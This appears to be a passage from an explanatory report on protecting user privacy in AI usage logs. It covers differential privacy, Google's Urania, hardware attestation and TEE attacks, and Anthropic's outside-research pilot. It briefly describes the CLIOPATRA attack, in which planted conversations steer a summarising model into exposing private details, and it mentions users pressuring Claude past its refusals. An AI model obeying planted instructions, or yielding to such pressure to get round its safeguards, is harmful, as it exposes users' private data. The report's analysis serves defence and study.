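The test also left out the attack in *CLIOPATRA*, which uses planted conversations. In its rules, Anthropic assumes an outsider who works only from published material. The company considered planted conversations and judged them possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. An attacker wouldn't know the question or the dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to get through sampling, automatic checks and human review.

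*CLIOPATRA* objects that outside researchers, or people they know, could have inside information about a study. In the pilot, the researchers wrote the questions themselves. Anthropic reviews their designs and first tries them on public chats, which should expose a suspicious question. These checks would not expose a researcher who asked an innocent-looking question and secretly planted conversations to exploit it. The main obstacle would then be the sampling rate, which outsiders don't know.

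### Differential privacy

Testing can show that a particular attack failed. Differential privacy sets a limit on every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet, by adding randomness to whatever a company publishes. A procedure M satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set E of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) controls the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no published result can be more than e, or about 2.7, times as likely with Marta's conversation in the data as without it.

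This limits how much anyone can learn about Marta from a release. Suppose her manager thinks there is a 10% chance that one of her conversations is in the data. At ε = 1, the release could justify raising that estimate to at most 23%.

The simplest way to protect a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far the noise strays from zero, is

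√2 × Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one user could change the count. If each user can add only one conversation, then Δ = 1 and the standard deviation at ε = 1 is about 1.4. If each may add twenty, it is about 28. The damage depends on the size of the true count:

| True count | Noise as a share of the count, one conversation per user | Noise as a share of the count, up to twenty per user |
|---|---|---|
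| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 1,140 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 5% | 94% |
| 5 | 28% | 566% |

The count of 1,140 matches the number of conversations with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations. That finding would still hold at either level of noise. The count of five is about the number of conversations that broke Anthropic's election rules in its sample of 250,000, and the higher level of noise would make that result worthless. Even a true count of 30 would have an 11% chance of being reported as zero or less.

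The noise therefore distorts counts of rare harms most, and these are often the harms safety researchers care about. An analyst can reduce the noise by counting each user only once, but then a user who tried 300 times to get round a safeguard looks the same as one who tried once. A larger sample is a better solution where the data exist, because it increases the count without increasing the noise.

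In the company assistant example, adding noise at ε = 1 to both reports would hide Daniel, because the true difference between Friday and Monday is 1 and the combined noise has a standard deviation of 2. But the protection weakens with each further report, because the values of ε add up. Weekly reports at ε = 1 reach a total ε of 52 over a year, which offers almost no guarantee. To keep the yearly total at 1, the company would need noise with a standard deviation of about 74 in every report, which is larger than the count of 31 employees.

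### Urania, a differentially private counterpart to Clio

Descriptions of conversations are harder to protect than counts, because Laplace noise can't be added to text. *Urania*, from Google Research, avoids this problem by reducing conversations to keyword counts before generating any descriptions.

1. Models summarise the conversations and turn the summaries into embeddings, as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means sorts the conversations into clusters.
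3. The system adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that then fall below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords each from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise, and keeps the most frequent.
5. A model writes a name and a description for the cluster from those keywords alone.

Urania differs from Clio mainly in the last step. The model that writes Urania's descriptions receives no user text, so planted instructions can't reach it, and its descriptions can't reveal anything that the noisy keywords don't already contain. The keyword list also needs protection, since a rare word on it could expose whoever used it, so Google builds the list either from public chats or with a differentially private method that keeps only words found in many conversations.

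The Google researchers measured how much the privacy protection worsens results by running Urania on a public collection of chats and comparing its output with that of a simplified Clio. Each value of ε below is the total privacy budget used by four parts of the process.

| Setting | Total ε | Share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
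| "Very low privacy" | 17 | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | 8% |

Urania found 91% of the topics without noise, so the noise causes most of the loss. Much of that loss occurs in the clustering. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, but the share of topics found fell by 36%. The researchers suspect that the method systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. A safety team would want to know which kinds before treating a topic's absence from the results as evidence that users did not discuss it.

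The privacy settings are also weaker than their names suggest. At ε = 5, the guarantee would in the worst case let the manager's suspicion about Marta rise from 10% to 94%. At ε = 17, it would let a result become up to about 24 million times more likely. Real attackers may learn far less than these limits allow, but a company that chose such a setting would again be relying on tests.

The surviving descriptions can be vague. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio described the conversation as "Russian Language Support and Communication" and Urania described it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model judge preferred Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of their quality, because both sets averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge scored them separately.

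The main evidence that Urania resists attacks comes from *CLIOPATRA*. When the attacker named a disease, it was right 15% to 51% of the time against a version of Urania with ε = 25, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. Noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, which made the descriptions unreliable for the attacker. At ε = 50, the attacker was right 58% to 100% of the time. In Google's own test, the attack did only slightly better than chance against the simplified Clio, so the fact that it did no better against Urania proves little.

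Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a person who has many. If Marta had twenty conversations about her pay, their combined ε at the strongest setting could reach 100, compared with 5 for one conversation. The Google researchers list protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests for images from Nano Banana, Google's image model. The method suits this task well because popular trends involve many people. *SHIP* (2026), a newer differentially private system for finding patterns in text, uses Urania as one of its baselines.

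The fixed keyword list would make it harder to discover new kinds of misuse. If no word on the list describes a new kind of fraud, Urania will file it under something else, even if thousands of people are committing it. Urania's privacy guarantee covers only the published descriptions, and a language model on the company's own computers still has to read every conversation to produce them.

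## Can hardware prove that a log's keeper does not read it?

Clio, Urania and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing all use software to read conversations so that employees don't have to. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company that holds the conversations runs only that software. A user's device can partly check this if the software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor area designed to keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator.

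### A denial that nobody could check

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been working on closely related problems and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method the two were using.

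OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) acknowledges that a rumour prompted the effort, but says neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw the pair's work before its release. OpenAI thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule this out. Three days later, a spokesperson told Australia's ABC that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, asked why the denial covered only two months and how OpenAI could now be certain.

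Those two months include the pair's main breakthrough in mid-August but leave out most of their project, which had lasted about a year. OpenAI may simply have checked its records between the two statements. It also says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and it offered to show the pair its prompts. Buckmaster has not claimed to know whether OpenAI used the data. But outsiders can't check what a model learned in training, because prompts don't show it and the records that could are closed to them.

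If the Codex sessions had run on hardware that verifiably kept them from OpenAI, the company could have answered the question about training. It would still have needed another way to answer the question about the rumour, because hardware can't show what employees heard from other people.

Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, the Canadian developer Cohere began selling a version of its Model Vault service that runs in TEEs, at no extra charge. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read customers' data, and that every answer comes with evidence of the hardware and software that produced it. At launch, customers could confirm that they were getting the approved version of the software that serves Cohere's models, but they could not yet read all of its code, which Cohere planned to publish.

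One launch shows only that a seller expects demand. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the company changed its data retention, which is better evidence of demand.

### How remote attestation works

Ordinary encryption protects a message while it travels or sits on a disk. But a model needs the decrypted text to respond, and the operator of an ordinary server can copy that text from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts the memory and blocks access by the rest of the machine, including the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual computers on one physical one. Schneier writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEEs separate who runs a chip from who secures it. For instance, Microsoft might own the server while Intel or AMD designed the protection.

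Remote attestation lets a distant device check what is running in the TEE. Suppose Marta, the bakery worker, is about to send a message from her phone.

1. When the server starts, its processor measures the code. It computes a hash, a short number derived from the whole program. Changing one character of the program would change the hash.
2. The phone sends a random number. The processor puts this number, the hash, the version of the chip's own firmware and a public encryption key into a report. It signs the report with a secret key, which the chip's maker vouches for with a certificate.
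3. The phone checks the signature and the certificate. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, that the firmware has no known serious flaws, and that the hash is on a public list of approved programs.
4. If everything matches, the phone encrypts Marta's message so that only the program in the TEE can decrypt it. Otherwise it sends nothing. When a system stores data for later, a separate key service can do the checking and release the decryption key only to a program that passes.

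A valid report is strong evidence that a particular program is running on a genuine chip, but not that the program is harmless. The chip would also sign the hash of a program that emailed every message to its operator. To check for this, someone has to read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result's hash matches the one in the report. The report also can't show that the hardware is uncompromised, since anyone who stole the chip's signing key could sign a false report.

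In safety monitoring, attestation would help with the software update problem Tetali raised. Every new version would have a new hash, so a hospital could refuse to unlock its logs for a version nobody had examined.

Developers would also want to keep their detection rules secret. They could do this by publishing only an outer program that limits what leaves the TEE, for example to one of 80 possible signals, and loading the secret classifier into that program. The hospital would then know how much each alert could reveal, but not why the classifier had raised it.

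### Google's private analytics

Google uses attested hardware to learn how people use Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises recordings. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) gives the example of someone recording a reminder to call an insurance office, including a client's name, address and policy number.

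1. If the user has agreed to help improve the app, the phone may select the transcript for analysis. It attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the transcript and the privacy settings they must use.
2. The phone checks that its encryption key comes from an attested key service. It also checks that the service's software and the access policy appear in a public log, which prevents Google from secretly giving one user a different policy. It then encrypts and uploads the transcript.
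3. Google's ordinary servers store the transcript and move it around, but can't decrypt it. The key service, which runs in its own TEE, releases the decryption key only to programs that match the policy.
4. Inside a TEE, a small Gemma model reads the transcript and answers a question about it, such as what kind of recording it is. Here it would answer "reminder". The program then resets the model so that nothing carries over to the next transcript.
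5. Another attested program adds up the answers, limits how much each upload can contribute, and adds noise to satisfy differential privacy. Only then can an analyst at Google see the totals.

The phone can verify how Google protects the results, but not which question the model will answer, because Google leaves the question out of the access policy so that analysts can change it often. If an analyst wrote a question to single out one person, the noise would still hide that person's effect on the count. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) gives ε = 1 for published Recorder results and describes it as protecting each user. But Cheu and colleagues specify that the system protects each upload, so a user who uploads several times in the same period gets a weaker guarantee.

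The noise is needed even though nobody can see inside the TEE, because an operator could add fake uploads. Cheu and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose recordings are either all "normal" or split between two categories, "normal" and "embarrassing". The system sets one of its limits by ranking uploads from fewest to most categories and taking the number of categories 83% of the way up. The operator mixes Alice's encrypted upload with 82 fakes that have one category and 17 that have two. The 83rd value is then 1 if Alice has one category and 2 if she has two. If the system used the exact value, it would reveal whether Alice has "embarrassing" recordings even when the attested software worked perfectly, so Google adds noise to this calculation as well.

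Outsiders can't verify some of Google's promises. The key service erases old keys so that nobody can decrypt expired data, but it relies on a clock that Google supplies, and outsiders can't confirm when the data became unreadable. The operator may also learn something from side channels, which are indirect clues such as the length of an encrypted file, the time a program takes or the order in which it uses memory.

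#### What Google can still analyse

Google can count topics, estimate how often users seem frustrated, and have a second model grade the app's summaries against the transcripts. It could discover, for example, that summaries of medical appointments are wrong twice as often as summaries of business meetings, but engineers couldn't open one of the bad summaries to find out why. They might also be unable to run a follow-up analysis of the same recordings, because the paper's sample policy allows only one use of each upload.

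Rare problems are hard to measure this way, mainly because nobody can read the flagged transcripts to remove false alarms. Google's system has processed up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch. A model that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would add about 100 false cases, whereas noise at ε = 1 would usually change the count by only one or two if each user contributed once.

A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, but Google's production system ran a 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors, and Tandon lists speed and memory as obstacles to using models with more than 20 billion parameters. Google is working on support for faster chips.

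### Meta's Private Processing

Companies also use TEEs to answer individual requests without keeping a log they can read. Meta's Private Processing system does this to summarise WhatsApp messages and run Incognito Chat, a text-only way to talk to Meta's AI. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), the system uses AMD's and Nvidia's protected hardware. Meta extended Private Processing to its AI glasses in September 2026.

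*Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the glasses send a request to Meta. The glasses collect anonymous access tokens at random times, so Meta's login service can't match a request to an account. An outside company's relay forwards the request to Meta. The glasses check the server's attestation against a public ledger of approved software and refuse to connect if the check fails. If a feature needs to remember something, such as an earlier conversation, the TEE encrypts it with a key the user supplies, and Meta stores only the encrypted version.

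The most informative evidence about this system comes from an audit that Meta commissioned before launching it on WhatsApp. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security company found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Several would have let an attacker read messages while the phone's check still passed:

- The server loaded some settings after measuring its code. An insider at Meta could have used them to load a malicious program without changing the hash.
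- The hypervisor could describe imaginary hardware devices to the TEE, which would then give those devices access to its memory.
- The phone trusted the firmware's own account of which security patches it had. Compromised firmware could lie.
- The reports contained no random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have reused its report and keys indefinitely on a fake server anywhere in the world.

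Meta fixed these four problems. Of all 28, it fully fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concluded that the mistakes were in how Meta built the system, not in the basic idea, but expects other companies to make the same ones. A customer who hears that a service uses attestation should therefore ask who has audited the service and what they found.

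#### What Meta can still analyse

The model can refuse a dangerous request, and Meta could include a classifier in the attested software to block others. Meta could also use Google's method to release noisy daily counts of blocked requests, which would show a sudden increase but not who caused it. The anonymous tokens might prevent Meta from distinguishing repeated attempts by one person from single attempts by many. Meta's engineers also can't inspect the TEE's memory when something goes wrong, or search old Incognito chats for a newly discovered kind of misuse.

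Some people consider this loss a benefit. In *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, Constantin (2026) reports that accusation from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging app Signal and now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, makes the more limited argument that someone who doesn't feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. That is a real harm, and it would never appear in a usage log. But under a system like Meta's, Anthropic could not have identified the Russian espionage group's targets.

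### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's current server hardware that also undermines Nvidia's protected graphics chips. They built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a memory module and its slot and records encrypted data. The server hardware encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, and the resulting patterns let the researchers work out secret keys, including one used to sign attestation reports. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Another attack published that month, Battering RAM, used a device that cost about $50 but worked on an older type of memory.

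Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to resist this kind of physical attack, and AMD said it planned no fix. That answer is reasonable for customers worried about hackers on the internet, but much less reassuring for customers who want protection from the company that keeps the log, because that company or its cloud host owns the building and the machines.

Even so, an operator would find it harder to read a log this way than to query an ordinary database. Employees would have to tamper with servers and hide this from colleagues and auditors. If the system hides which server will handle a given person's request, they might have to tamper with many servers to find that person's messages.

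A stolen signing key is more dangerous, because an attacker could use it to forge reports for an unprotected machine. To counter this, Meta limits which processors its system trusts and publishes the identities of authorised machines, so a key taken from a second-hand chip should be useless. These measures do little against an operator who attacks an authorised machine.

Apple reduces that risk by dividing control. Its Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, now runs partly in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple controls the software and keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so an attacker with a key from only one should fail the check.

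An operator who controls the hypervisor can mount a side-channel attack without opening the server, by watching a program's timing and memory use from outside the TEE. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, cite two recent research projects, SNPeek and TDXray, as examples of the vulnerabilities that researchers regularly discover, and they expect more. AMD leaves much of the defence against such leaks to the software's developers.

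The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company NCC Group had found a different leak in Private AI Compute, Google's counterpart to Apple's service. A timing pattern in the relay that hides users' network addresses could identify users under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users at once would make the pattern hard to pick out. A successful attack would reveal who had sent a request but not its contents.

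Once researchers publish a flaw, attestation is useful only if the checking device stops trusting the affected machines. But Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022, vulnerable Intel systems still passed as trusted months after the flaws became public.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, doubts that TEEs make server-based AI compatible with private messaging. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, point out that end-to-end encryption helps guarantee mathematically that a messaging company can't read what its users send. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the phone, but a server needs the text of messages to summarise them.

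The objection is that TEEs rely on hardware for protection. Knodel contrasts them with encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that are hard to solve. TEE.fail shows that the hardware can be defeated with $1,000 of equipment and access to a server. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg calls the technology's foundations shaky, especially against a company as powerful as Meta.

Google's researchers have a good answer for one kind of task. Gascón and Raykova accept that TEEs will keep having flaws, so in their newest analytics system the server never decrypts an individual's data, even inside the TEE. As a simplified example, suppose three phones report whether a filter blocked an image, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the reported values are 1, 0 and 1.

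- Each phone adds a secret random number to its answer. With the numbers 57, 12 and 83, the server receives 58, 12 and 84, which add up to 154.
- A small committee of phones helps the server learn the total of the random numbers, 152, but none of the individual ones.
- The server subtracts 152 from 154 and learns that two phones blocked an image, but not which two.

The real protocol uses much larger numbers and stronger encryption, and adds noise before releasing the total. An attacker who broke into the TEE would find only encrypted answers. Google plans to use the system with SafetyCore, an Android service that supports features such as warnings about unwanted content. The aim is to measure how well SafetyCore's classifiers work without collecting what people sent or received.

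This works because the server only has to add numbers. The phone must first run the classifier and turn the image into a 1 or a 0, so the method can't yet replace a server that reads and summarizes a long conversation. For that task, EFF is still right that a WhatsApp user who sends messages to a TEE accepts a weaker guarantee than encryption alone provided.

For most of the usage logs that AI developers keep today, a TEE would not replace end-to-end encryption, because there is none. When a hospital sends discharge notes to a developer, for example, the developer's servers already process the text, and only contracts and internal rules restrict its staff. A well-audited TEE would be an improvement, even if a determined operator could still break it.

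## What can outside researchers find out while the developer keeps the logs?

Most large studies of how people use AI come from the companies that sell it, because they have the conversations. These companies choose the questions, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups choose the questions. It ran the analysis on its own servers with Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) and gave the groups only the aggregate results. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

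### The pilot, step by step

Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people work with Claude, and the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how they feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much time Claude saves programmers.

1. Each group wrote the questions that Claude would answer about every conversation, such as how serious the user's task was.
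2. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped the groups put these questions into a form the tool could handle. It says it checked for legal risk but did not steer the groups towards flattering results.
3. Anthropic ran the questions on the public WildChat conversations, and the groups could then revise them one last time.
4. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final questions on about 250,000 conversations for each group, all from April and May 2026.
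5. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description, redacted or removed some, and sent the rest to the groups.
6. The groups had about 60 days to write up their results. Anthropic reviewed the drafts for accuracy and asked for some corrections to the way they described its method.

Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code sessions from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. All the conversations came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and Anthropic left out its Team, Enterprise and API customers. The sample would therefore not include discharge notes written through a hospital's Enterprise account, although it might include a doctor's questions from a personal account.

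Anthropic published the exact outputs that the groups received, so anyone can reanalyse the aggregates. In early December, Anthropic's page still described the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished, so Stanford's was the only study that outsiders could examine in detail.

### Stanford's measure of serious work

For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, Claude judged how hard the result of each task would be to undo, who would see it, and how much harm a mistake could do. It then chose one of four levels, or "not applicable" if the conversation had no task with clear stakes.

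| Level | Example in Claude's instructions | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Throwaway code | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | Draft of a team presentation | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | Client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 29% |
| High-stakes | Regulatory filing | 12% | 8% |
| Not applicable | Casual chat | – | 34% |

The researchers' main result is that 56% of conversations with a task, or about 37% of all conversations, were consequential or high-stakes. Anthropic summarized this as "over half of Claude conversations", which is true only if one excludes the third that had no such task. The threshold for consequential work is also fairly low. Polishing an email to a client counts, and most people probably wouldn't be surprised that AI helps with that.

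With so many conversations, chance would change the 56% by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but errors in Claude's labels could change it much more. If Claude found 90% of the serious tasks but also labelled 20% of the others as serious, the true share would be 51%.

The researchers tested each question on ten WildChat conversations. At first, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with their own labels only 56% of the time, so they rewrote the questions until it agreed on every conversation in the sample. This was a sensible way to improve the questions, but the final agreement is a poor measure of their accuracy because the wording had been fitted to those conversations. Even ten new conversations would have been too few to measure accuracy well, since a model that is right 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right.

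They then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread across the available categories:

H_norm = H / log K, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of conversations in category i and K is the number of categories. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are spread evenly across the categories. The question about stakes scored 0.75, so it separated conversations into different categories. But a program that chose labels at random would score close to 1, so a high score is not evidence that the labels are correct.

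In one check, Claude answered a separate yes-or-no question and classified 7.8% of conversations as high-stakes, almost exactly the share found with the main question. But the same kind of model answered both questions using nearly the same definition. The agreement shows that Claude applied the definition consistently, but a person might have applied it differently.

With transcripts, the researchers could have read a few hundred of the 19,447 conversations that Claude labeled high-stakes and counted the mistakes. They acknowledge that they couldn't validate the labels on Claude.ai data or examine single conversations. The tables they received also combine only two questions at a time. They could see how often people used Claude's answer unchanged in high-stakes work, but not how often people did so in high-stakes legal work after Claude had made an error. Finding that out would require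 another run and another privacy review.

The study has some direct use for safety analysis, though less than its subject suggests. Claude found friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, in 49.7% of conversations. Hallucination, in which a model makes something up, was the source in 8.3% of those, or about 4% of all conversations. The hallucination figure is best read as a count of visible failures. If Claude invented a court case and the user put it straight into a legal filing, the conversation could look smooth to both the user and the model that later labelled it.

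### Oxford's work on how people feel

In Oxford's early results, users tended to be positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and to push back in conversations where it refused or disagreed. The researchers also found that the relationships among states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment closely resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing. Anthropic's summary gives no correlations or other figures, so readers can't tell how strong these patterns are.

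The result about refusals is hard to interpret because the published categories only show that a refusal and an argument happened in the same conversation, not which came first. A refusal may make a user argue, or an argumentative user may ask for things that Claude refuses. Someone with the transcripts could check the order.

Claude also judged both sides of each exchange. If it reads a conversation as friendly, it may describe both the user and the assistant as warm for that reason alone, which would produce a correlation even if the user was only being polite. Anthropic warns that it did not validate questions about users' emotions or the model's behaviour in its 2024 paper on the tool, so the accuracy figures in that paper apply only to sorting by topic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading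 descriptions.

### METR's comparison of Claude models

METR asked Claude to estimate how long each programming task would have taken without AI, and compared the estimate with the time it actually took:

time-savings factor = estimated time without AI / actual time with AI

If Claude estimates that a job would have taken three hours and the programmer finished it in one, the time-savings factor is 3. Anthropic chose a sampling period that included the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare use before and after. In preliminary results, METR found that newer models save significantly more time than older ones, but neither METR nor Anthropic has published the size of the difference.

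METR also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This correlation is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much time any of them saves. Suppose Claude overestimates the time for every task by half. A true time-savings factor of 2 for the old model would appear as 3, and a true factor of 3 for the new one would appear as 4.5. Both figures are too high, but the new model's factor is still correctly 1.5 times the old one's.

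The comparison would fail if the error differed between models. Programmers might give a new model their hardest problems, and Claude might overestimate hard problems more than easy ones. People who switch to a new model in its first week may also be faster programmers than those who wait.

METR had already tried a similar method on its own staff, where such problems are easier to investigate. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covered Claude Code transcripts from seven technical employees in one month, with only 34 known completion times to test the estimates against. According to the paper, the time-savings factor probably overstates the total benefit, because transcripts leave out work done without AI. People also tend to do tasks they specialise in, so they would have needed less time than the "experienced software engineers"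 assumed in the model's estimates. The pilot had a far larger sample with the same two biases, but METR could no longer open a strange transcript and ask its author what had happened.

### How independent were the studies?

Anthropic chose the three groups because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with a rough first attempt. That is a reasonable way to start a pilot, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a group it didn't know, or a persistent critic. Anthropic paid for the runs on Claude data, and the Stanford researchers had a seed grant from their university.

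The contracts let Anthropic review the work for accuracy and for anything that could compromise user privacy, help people break its rules, or reveal its confidential information. They also let the groups publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic. The right to review for accuracy could give a developer broad power if misused, because people often dispute an unwelcome result by disputing the method. Anthropic says it used this right only to correct descriptions of its method and data, but it has not published the drafts, so readers cannot verify this.

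#### What Anthropic removed

| Group | Share of reviewed clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford, not counting the question withheld entirely | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic told the groups which clusters it had changed and why. It says it shared most of the clusters that described misuse and held back only those that described how users got round its safeguards. Stanford's paper says Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations "that did not comply with their usage policies", which a reader could easily take to mean that the remaining data contain no misuse. Anthropic's account is more specific and better fits the published results, which include a cluster of users who put emotional and social pressure on Claude to get past its refusals.

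Removals on this scale hardly affect Stanford's main result. If Anthropic had taken 4.28% of the conversations out of the sample, putting them back would leave the 56% figure between 52% and 59%, whatever they contained. The removals matter far more for research on misuse, because a method of defeating the safeguards that appeared in 1% of conversations could be missing completely. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about what people try to do with Claude but little about which attempts succeed.

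#### More access, less freedom to publish

METR has since had much closer access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material.

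Anthropic's low removal rates in the usage pilot seem less generous by comparison, because the groups never saw anything very sensitive and there was little to redact. Readers of the October assessment have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence it saw. Readers of the usage studies can inspect all the evidence the groups had, but they have to trust that Anthropic drew a fair sample and ran the agreed analysis. Attested hardware of the kind Google uses could prove which program ran, but not that nobody had filtered the conversations beforehand.

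### Getting the data another way

#### Donated conversations

A researcher can ask users to download their own chat histories and share them. The developer then has no say in the questions or the results, although it still decides what the download contains. The researcher can read the text, follow one person for months, and ask that person what happened next. Marta, for example, could say whether the message about her missing pay worked.

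Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used a similar approach to study YouTube. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), more than 37,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them report videos they regretted watching. YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71% of the reported videos. Such a study can prove that a problem exists without the company's help, but it can't show how common the problem is, because people who volunteer to report bad videos are not typical viewers.

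Consent is clearer than in the Anthropic pilot but still incomplete, because Marta can agree to share her chat without her manager, who appears in it, having any say. People are also likely to hold back the conversations that embarrass them most, and employees usually have no right to donate conversations that belong to their employer.

Donations could help most by improving the check on Claude's labels, which is the weakest part of the pilot. If Claude users donated 1,000 conversations, Stanford's researchers could label them by hand and compare the results with Claude's labels. An agreement rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The conversations would still come from volunteers, but they would resemble Claude traffic more closely than WildChat does.

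#### Public collections

WildChat's creators offered free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. Zhao and colleagues described the original collection of about a million conversations in 2024. Anyone can read the chats, use them to study a new question the same day, and check someone else's labels. The three groups could do none of this with Claude's data.

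A drawback of WildChat is that people behave differently when they know their words will become public, and a free chatbot attracts particular kinds of users. Anthropic noticed a casual and creative slant in the data, and Stanford's researchers cite evidence that the user population is skewed. A safety researcher could use WildChat to develop a test for dangerous medical advice, but shouldn't use it to estimate how many people receive such advice from Claude. Also, nobody can reliably withdraw a conversation once thousands of people have downloaded it.

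#### Remote queries

In a remote-query system, the company keeps the records and the researcher sends it a program to run on them. OpenMined, a non-profit, builds software for this. The researcher writes the program using fake data with the same structure as the real records. The company inspects the program, runs it on the real data and returns the result if it approves.

OpenMined and the Christchurch Call ran a trial in which outside researchers studied recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion without receiving users' records. The Christchurch Call is a group of governments and technology companies formed after the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in New Zealand. OpenMined has also worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but that work tested a model rather than studying its users.

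Anthropic's pilot was already close to this arrangement, with WildChat as the fake data, but the three groups could only write questions for a fixed tool. With remote queries, Stanford could have submitted a program that cross-tabulated the answers to three questions or compared the start of a conversation with its end. Anthropic would have needed to check each program for ways to extract private text, which is harder than checking a list of questions.

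| Route | Whose use it covers | Whose consent it needs | Who can block a question or result? | Can researchers read the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | A random sample of consumer users | Claude Code users who had agreed to training; Anthropic describes no separate opt-in for Claude.ai users | Anthropic, on the agreed grounds | No |
| Donated conversations | Volunteers | Each donor, but not the people they mention | Nobody at the developer | Yes |
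| Public collections | People who accepted publication in return for free access | Each user | Nobody, after publication | Yes |
| Remote queries | Whatever the company makes available | Depends on the company's terms and the law | The company | Usually not |

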